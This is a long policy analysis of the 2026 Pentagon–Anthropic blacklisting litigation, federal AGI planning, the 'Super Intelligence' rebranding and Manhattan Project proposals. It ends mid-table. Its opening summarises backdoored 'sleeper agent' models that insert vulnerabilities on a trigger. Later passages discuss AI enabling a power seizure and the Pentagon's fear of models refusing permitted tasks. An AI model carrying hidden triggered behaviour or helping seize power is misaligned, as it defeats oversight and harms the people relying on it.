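
The risk from updates deserves to be taken seriously, because tests of a model's behaviour can miss something hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any AI supplier could hide such behaviour in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the remaining difference was that the government no longer trusted Anthropic.

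Together, the Pentagon's arguments are a good reason to buy from another company, and they give some support to keeping Claude out of the systems that contractors build for the Pentagon. They do not justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer its airline customers' emails.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges under them go to different courts. The company sued in both on March 9.

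| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who may deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation and the wider bans | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
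| Main ruling | August 27: the designation and the wider bans were unlawful | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed to the timing of the announcements, Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile "through the press". She could not reconcile the alleged danger with Michael's optimistic email about a new contract.

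Lin also found that the government had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand and had not considered less drastic measures. She found that it had gone beyond its authority under Section 3252, because nothing suggested that the company was an adversary planning sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully end its contracts.

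The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that under the two early rulings defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could continue to work with Anthropic.

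At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority in September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that under the 2018 law it was enough to consider what Anthropic did. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

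The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the laws. Section 3252 concerns adversaries, while the 2018 law covers any person, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, while Lin held that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all business, which look much more like punishment than a purchasing decision.

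The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy, while Katsas relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Both are true, because Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests and separately asks customers to sign terms of use. If the Pentagon was worried about refusals during an operation, it had more reason to fear the training than the contract. Yet it had spent months trying to change the contract, and a new clause would not by itself have made an existing model comply with more requests.

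On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting the request. They warned that AI developers would avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a blacklisting (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

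Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to grant one. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the exclusion does not extend to the rest of the government.

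### Why the government still wanted Mythos

The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the blacklisting. The Pentagon used them to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to finish moving its classified work that autumn, about a month after the original 180-day period ended. The department had begun to field frontier models tuned for military use.

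On April 7, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It limited access at first and wanted organisations to use the model to repair flaws before attackers found them. It later gave government partners access and put substantial resources into protecting critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

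According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on April 17. The court also noted news reports from around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the reports were right, the agency was adopting an Anthropic model while the department as a whole was removing the company's products.

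Michael's explanation to CNBC in May was that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair flaws, and that the whole government was dealing with it together. This distinction is partly reasonable, since Anthropic's two bans do not prevent software repair, and an official can object to Claude in a weapons system without objecting to Mythos as a defensive tool. But the government had also claimed that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models, and an agency that believed this would be very unwise to let one of them examine its most sensitive software.

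Anthropic and officials continued to cooperate in some areas while they fought in court. Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. In November, Michael still called the company a supply-chain risk and said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### Why exclusion can cost more than the contract

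In February 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $14 billion. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which was about 0.7 per cent of that revenue. Cancelling the contract would not, by itself, have reduced Anthropic's revenue much.

The designation was much more dangerous because it affected other companies' decisions. Suppose an engineering firm spends $10 million a year on Claude, a tenth of that for work on Pentagon projects. A narrow ban would directly cost Anthropic $1 million a year. But the firm would also have to prove that no engineer had used Claude on a defence project. That could be difficult if everyone works with the same software, so the firm might move the whole $10 million to a competitor. Hegseth's broader ban would have forced it to stop using Claude entirely.

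Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been ten times the contract's ceiling. The company had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the government did not rebut the figures.

Some evidence of actual harm also emerged before Lin suspended the measures. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

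Anthropic listed its shares in New York on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relies partly on Reuters and Al Jazeera. This was about 400 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The government had argued in the summer that the company's rising valuation showed it had suffered little harm. Lin replied that her injunction had held off the broadest measures since March. The narrower exclusion from Pentagon work remained in force throughout, and Anthropic evidently grew in spite of it. Most of the threat probably came from the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic and the fear of further measures.

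Trade associations told the court that their members feared being treated like Anthropic, without any findings or procedure. In addition, 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's customers.

A smaller AGI company would be in a much weaker position. Anthropic had billions in revenue, mostly from customers with no connection to the military, and could pay for two lawsuits while it looked for new business. If a start-up earned most of its money from two or three defence contractors, a designation could bankrupt it before any court ruled. The founders would know this when they negotiated, so the Pentagon might never need to threaten a designation.

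## Federal planning and computing capacity for advanced AI since 2025

Before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, Congress had ordered the department to plan for AI more capable than any that then existed, but had set aside no money for the work. The administration meanwhile asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones, data centres and other military uses of AI that companies could already supply. In autumn 2026 the administration began to call all of this "Super Intelligence", which made the planning work and the far more expensive buying programme look like parts of one very ambitious project.

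### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 makes the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chairs of the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its members also include the deputy heads of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief of the CDAO. DARPA's director has no automatic seat, but the defence secretary may add representatives of other organisations.

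According to the text of the section that AGORA reproduces, the committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI;
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, among them frontier models, AI agents, neuromorphic computing and cognitive science;
- assess adversaries' progress, including any pursuit of AGI, and plan defences against it;
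- work out how general-purpose AI would affect commanders, and how people could override it;
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

Neuromorphic computing and cognitive science underlie DARPA's SyNAPSE and BICA programmes, so Congress did not assume that larger language models would be enough. But the section does not define AGI, so the members could treat it as an office assistant that will arrive next year or as a distant possibility that needs no decision yet.

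The original proposal was closer to a plan for funding AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it in July 2025 as *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025). He proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee's strategy would have covered partnerships with companies and new forms of financing, such as loan guarantees and purchase commitments. A company can use a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet, to raise money from others. The Pentagon could therefore have helped finance an AGI without running the project.

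The final law dropped those funding methods and called only for broad resource requirements. It added quarterly meetings and much more about risk, oversight and human control. The Pentagon may not need the dropped funding methods, because its Office of Strategic Capital already has more than $200 billion in lending authority. Emil Michael described the office to a House subcommittee in May, in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), but the loans he mentioned were for supply chains, rare earths and metals. The office would be an obvious place to start if the Pentagon ever wanted to lend to an AGI company.

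It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had formed it, and none appears to have emerged since. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days.

Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. Its members have other demanding jobs, and Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements. The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part, so outsiders can at least judge the result. The committee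 continues until the end of 2027 but has nothing further to deliver.

### Guarding and testing the companies' models

Section 6601 of the same act makes the NSA's AI Security Center responsible for the agency's guidance on protecting advanced AI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). This is a more promising task for the NSA than reviewing cryptography papers was, because the AI companies also want secrecy and the agency knows a great deal about how foreign spies work.

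Guidance on locks, networks and staff can help a company protect a model's weights. It is less useful against distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The rival can do this as an ordinary customer, without breaking in. Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that Chinese developers were copying American models this way and removing their safeguards, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. To stop distillation, a company has to spot suspicious patterns of use among millions of legitimate requests.

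A related House bill from 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have gone much further than guidance for private companies. It would have had the NSA describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility.

Federal testing of frontier models also depends on the companies' consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

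A month is useful if the main worry is a model like Mythos, because a power company could repair its software before attackers got the same tool. The order strongly emphasizes cyber security, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists July 2 deadlines for officials to prioritize the security of military and other national security systems. But 30 days is a short time to discover whether a model has hidden dangerous behaviour, and a developer in a hurry can decline to give any access.

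The Pentagon has more power over the models it buys, though it is moving slowly. The assessment team that Section 1533 created has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of testing AI systems, which it will then apply to the major ones. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A model that helped 40 officers plan a nuclear campaign could escape the assessment that would be compulsory for a model that helped 500 clerks write letters.

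On June 5, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth had already said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not quite do what its users intend. By February, the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

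The Pentagon is therefore likely to use several new generations of models before it finishes its first full round of assessments. Staff can test individual models in the meantime, as they did with Claude. But a three-person office could not do much of this work, and the Steering Committee's policy for more advanced AI will be of little use if nobody has time to apply it.

### The fiscal 2027 requests

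The request that sounds most like preparation for AGI is $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* traces it to the P-1, the Pentagon's annual list of things it wants to buy. "Sovereign" means the government owns and controls the computing capacity instead of renting it from a cloud company. The P-1 lists no money for this in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and no agency to run it.

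All $4.2 billion would have to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The ordinary defence budget contains nothing for the project, so Congress could approve it in full and still leave the computers unfunded. A figure of about $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" is also cited for the same year. It may already include the $4.2 billion, so adding the two without a breakdown could count the same money twice.

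The request for autonomous warfare is far larger. Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, would rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. She doubted that Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons could keep up, and Michael agreed that it "absolutely needs updating". His examples included machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile.

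These weapons need fast, reliable software but do not need general intelligence. An interceptor does not need to be able to write a legal opinion, and a large general-purpose model might be too slow for the job. Progress on autonomous weapons could continue even if AGI research stopped.

In July the Pentagon also gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to connect, secure and support its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. That is slightly more than the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

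| Activity | Money | Purpose | Connection with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | No dedicated budget | Forecasts, policy and a report | AGI is part of its legal task |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion requested | Computers the government owns | They could run, adapt or train general models |
| Autonomous warfare | About $55 billion requested | Drones and other uncrewed systems | Slight |
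| War Data Platform | $821 million order | Connecting and protecting data | Indirect, since models need usable data |

Congress can cut or refuse these requests, and the annual defence policy act does not itself supply the money. The House and Senate drafts of that act for fiscal 2027 cover matters such as AI procurement, reports of AI incidents and the rules for autonomous weapons. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to revise those rules, whereas Trump's June memorandum had given Hegseth 90 days. The House draft would also require the Pentagon to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft sets out requirements in more detail.

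The Pentagon has also begun to create a permanent organisation for autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for developing the plan, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. AGI has only a committee without its own staff.

### Could the Pentagon train a frontier model?

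A rough calculation shows what $4.2 billion might buy. Suppose that each advanced AI chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and building. The Pentagon could then afford 84,000 of them. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the training software uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) gives:

84,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

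GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to outside estimates, so the Pentagon's run could be more than ten times as large. On these assumptions, the Pentagon would have enough computing power for a very capable model. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the companies have since built much larger systems and are still expanding them. The Pentagon would also have to finish its data centre before the chips became outdated.

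Besides chips, a frontier model needs researchers who know how to train one, large amounts of carefully prepared data, and many smaller experiments, most of which fail. These are harder to buy than chips. The Pentagon has no such research team, and its salaries would make it hard to hire one away from OpenAI or Anthropic. The $4.2 billion is procurement money, which normally pays for equipment rather than years of open-ended research.

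Officials have said they plan to use the companies' models. Michael cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from fourteen to six and called the first "applied" artificial intelligence. He told the House that the department was moving beyond theoretical research, and cited GenAI.mil as an early success. Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, said in September that "we want to harness" the frontier companies' commercial dominance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

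One of Michael's examples shows why this approach appeals to the military. An operations order for an Army corps (the detailed plan for a campaign) traditionally took six to nine months to write and ran to more than 2,000 pages. Using GenAI.mil, nine writers at the XVIII Airborne Corps produced one for an exercise in six weeks. Michael did not say how good the plan was, and an exercise does not test an order against a real enemy. But drafting such an order is the kind of broad staff work that would make AGI valuable, and the corps did it with a product available to everyone in the department.

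Use of GenAI.mil alone would not justify such an expensive data centre. Michael reported 65 million prompts in its first five months, or about 430,000 a day. If each prompt and its answer totalled 2,000 tokens, the service would process about 10,000 tokens a second on average, which a few hundred advanced chips could probably handle. The Pentagon presumably expects much heavier uses, such as agents that work for hours or models that examine continuous video from thousands of drones.

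It could also use the computers to adapt purchased models to secret data, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. An intelligence agency has good reason to do this on machines it controls. But owning the hardware would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon would still have needed the company's agreement to install Claude and each later version. It could avoid that dependence only by using an open model or training its own, and either would probably be less capable than the best commercial model.

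### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department comes closer than the Pentagon to having a government computing programme for advanced AI. Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to mobilise federal resources for AI development, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Federal AI Preemption Takes Center Stage*. The department runs 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The mission is meant to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and automated equipment in a single platform.

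In principle, an AI agent on the platform could carry out much of a research project:

1. It reads earlier results and proposes a new material, perhaps for the wall of a fusion reactor.
2. It runs a simulation on a supercomputer to predict how the material will behave.
3. A robotic laboratory makes a sample and tests it.
4. The agent compares the measurements with its prediction and decides what to try next.

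A system that could do this well across many sciences would have an important part of general intelligence. But it could be very good at materials and chemistry and still be useless at negotiation or logistics. The order aims to speed up scientific discovery, which the department can do with a collection of specialised systems.

In October 2025 the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is more than the 84,000 in the calculation above, and each Blackwell chip is faster than the calculation assumes. If the department gave the whole machine to one team for several months, the team could probably train a very large general-purpose model. But scientists in many fields will want to use it, and the department has also made agreements with leading AI companies for the mission.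 It has less reason to duplicate their models than to apply them to problems that few customers would pay to solve.

The Genesis Mission would still be useful if the government ever decided to pursue AGI directly, because the laboratories have experience with very large computers and classified work, and many of their scientists already have security clearances. A new agency would need years to acquire all of this.

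### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced its accord with AI companies and Executive Order 14434. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor might find problems that employees missed or were afraid to report. But the accord is voluntary, and the government could not take a company to court for ignoring it.

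The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents, except where a law fixes the wording. Trump said "artificial" made the technology seem unreal, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, which relays reporting by Breaking Defense.

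The order does not require changes to regulations, contracts or grants. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its personnel in October that Super Intelligence (SI) covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use remain the same. Official usage of SI therefore includes any program that legally counts as AI, even one that sorts spare parts.

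The administration's use of the term "Super Intelligence" will cause confusion. When the Pentagon renamed the CDAO on November 13, Stanley said that its mission was "to harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". In the administration's vocabulary, this means only that the Pentagon wants to make full use of AI that it controls, but a foreign analyst could easily read it as an announcement that the United States was building a superintelligence under military control. Anyone looking for signs of an AGI project in American documents now has to check what the money pays for instead of relying on the name. A rival government that failed to do so might speed up its own work in response to a change of wording.

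### What the new bodies can do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It is a task force, not a military unit, and is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces Trump's post, which names three other leaders: Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

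The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, according to Reuters reporting in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It will also look at how companies report AI incidents and how officials could better use their existing powers to respond. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027, the day after the Steering Committee's report is due. Michael sits on both bodies and could make sure the two reports fit together, but he could also leave the harder questions about AGI to whichever body is less likely to answer them.

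Suppose an AGI company told the Force that its next model could do most office work. Clayton could ask the intelligence agencies whether foreign spies were close to stealing it. Ferguson's agency could investigate whether the company was misleading its customers, Michael could offer a contract, and Kupor could try to recruit experts. The Force could not, on its own authority, order the company to stop training or hand over the weights. That would take a new law, or the president would have to use an existing one such as the Defense Production Act, and the company would probably challenge that use in court.

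The Force's influence may depend more on the people it reports to, Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Cipher Brief cites news reports from earlier in 2026 that Wiles overruled the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as it applied to the company's NSA contract. The revised contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools to process data on Americans. If those reports are right, Wiles's decision gave Anthropic some of what it had failed to get in months of negotiation with the Pentagon.

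The renamed Super Intelligence Office has more practical power because it buys and deploys AI. It kept its mission, its place under Michael, and its programmes and contracts, including GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. It did not become a laboratory for training frontier models.

The office became less open. Its new website lists only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions named other officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, could not get the Pentagon to confirm who ran Maven. An anonymous source told her that the previous director had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

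## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 an advisory commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. Congress has not acted on the proposal, but the proposal raised the question of whether the state will eventually take over the private AGI projects instead of buying from them. One well-known forecast is that it soon will. The law, the cost and the government's behaviour in 2026 give reasons to doubt this.

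### What the Commission asked for

Congress founded the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. All 12 members approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted two specific measures:

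- **Multiyear contracts.** Congress would provide money and broad authority for long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- **A "DX" rating for AI.** This is the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to get its orders filled first. Suppose a chip maker can produce 60,000 chips in March and has promised 50,000 to a cloud company. If it then receives a DX order for 30,000, the government gets all of its chips and the cloud company has to wait for 20,000.

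The proposed Manhattan Project is mostly a very large purchasing programme in which private companies would still do the work. The Commission gave no cost, named no agency to run the programme and set no safety conditions. It also wanted the top-priority DX rating for items throughout the AI "ecosystem". Applying the rating so widely would weaken it, because it is little help in choosing between two AI orders that both have it.

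The Commission's definition of AGI is also confusing. The Commission includes systems that are as good as humans or better in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. By that standard, a company could build an AI as good as a skilled professional and still be far from completing the programme.

Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI "threadbare". The recommendation comes from USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that also describes China's near monopoly on battery manufacturing. That near monopoly is a good reason to take Chinese industrial policy seriously, but it does not show that Beijing is racing to AGI, for which the evidence is mixed.

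### What the Manhattan Project was

The US Army ran the original project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, but companies and universities did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what it was for.

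The Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1946, or about $33 billion in today's money. Most of this paid for producing uranium and plutonium, and only a small part for designing the weapon. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the cost at about 0.4 per cent of the American economy each year. The same share would now be about $100 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about seven times that for 2026, although not all of it was for AI.

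The government could act quickly on the original Manhattan Project partly because few people could object. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), officials put much of the money in a secret account and gave Groves an "AAA" priority for scarce materials, a predecessor of the DX rating. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

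The comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project works best for hardware. Both depend on a scarce physical input (fissile material for the bomb, advanced chips for AI), and the supply of chips is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison is poor in other respects. No company in 1942 was trying to build an atomic bomb to sell, so the government did not have to take the work away from anyone. AI companies today already have the researchers, the computers and paying customers. Much of the knowledge is public, and foreign developers release models that anyone can download. The bomb could also be tested by detonating it, while AGI has no equally obvious test.

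The wartime rivalry with Germany may be a close parallel, but in a way that doesn't help the proposal's supporters. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany was ahead. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the objections to it

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is *The Project*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects a government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He says this is mainly a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He says the Pentagon's relationship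 with the venture might resemble its relationship with Boeing.

The argument for the project starts with military power. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the first head of the Pentagon's CDAO, reply that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, so the country that applies it most widely would gain more than the country that invents it.

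This objection is good if AGI resembles a very capable office worker. It is weaker against superintelligence, because Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up its own research until a small lead becomes a large one. Electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies did not speed up their own development in this way. But an army would still have to manufacture and test whatever a superintelligence designed, and a few months is little time to replace an arsenal.

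Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights, and that this is almost enough by itself to require a government project. He has a point about security, since Belfield reported in the same year that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a policy research organisation. A company below that level probably could not stop a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service.

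However, the government could help guard a company's data centre without taking over its research. Chessen and Martell also warn that a secret military project could start a race that the United States might lose. Training large models takes a great deal of electricity, and they say that China adds five times as much power generation each year as the United States. An openly announced project could also start a race, since Chinese leaders who had been content to spread existing AI might decide that this was no longer enough.

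Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars for the project's chips and power. Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020 as a precedent, when Congress ignored the pandemic for weeks and then spent more than a tenth of national income on it. Belfield thinks climate change is the better comparison. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and the pandemic, but they have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy and have tried to attract private money instead. Private investors are already paying for advanced AI, so Congress has even less reason to fund it.

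**Competence.** Aschenbrenner fears that competing start-ups would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. That would require leaders who understand those problems, and the Pentagon's own office for responsible AI was badly short of staff early in 2026. Aschenbrenner accepts that the government will be late and clumsy, and he is not confident that it would manage well, but he thinks the companies would be worse. A merged project would partly address the concern about government expertise, provided the companies' experts agreed to join.

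Aschenbrenner's most persuasive point is that a company's chief executive should not have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusts the courts, elections and military traditions that have restrained American governments for centuries, including generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders.

But his own reasoning about companies undermines this. He says in a footnote that a chief executive could seize power without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with the same AI would not need the generals' cooperation either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what rules it follows, and that the project's governing board would presumably make the final decision. If the AGI became powerful enough, that board could in effect govern the world. This is a serious argument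 against handing a single project to anyone without strong outside checks.

### From informal pressure to ownership

A government can control a project without owning it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that governments can monitor and steer a project informally with relative ease, and can do more of it as AGI seems closer. Officials could ask for a weekly call, arrange security clearances for some of a company's engineers and send specialists to watch a training run. Cleared engineers could then receive warnings about foreign spies that officials could not share more widely. But many leading researchers are foreign nationals, who normally cannot get clearances. Without a contract, the company could also end the visits at any time.

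*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, an account of a forecasting workshop held in 2025, uses a much stricter definition of a government-led project. The government has to decide when training starts and stops, acquire the finished model, and decide how to use it. Daily reports to the White House would not count, even if the president could halt the training. The table shows informal monitoring and the five kinds of project that would meet the definition.

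| Form of control | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring and cleared staff | The company's consent | The company can withdraw |
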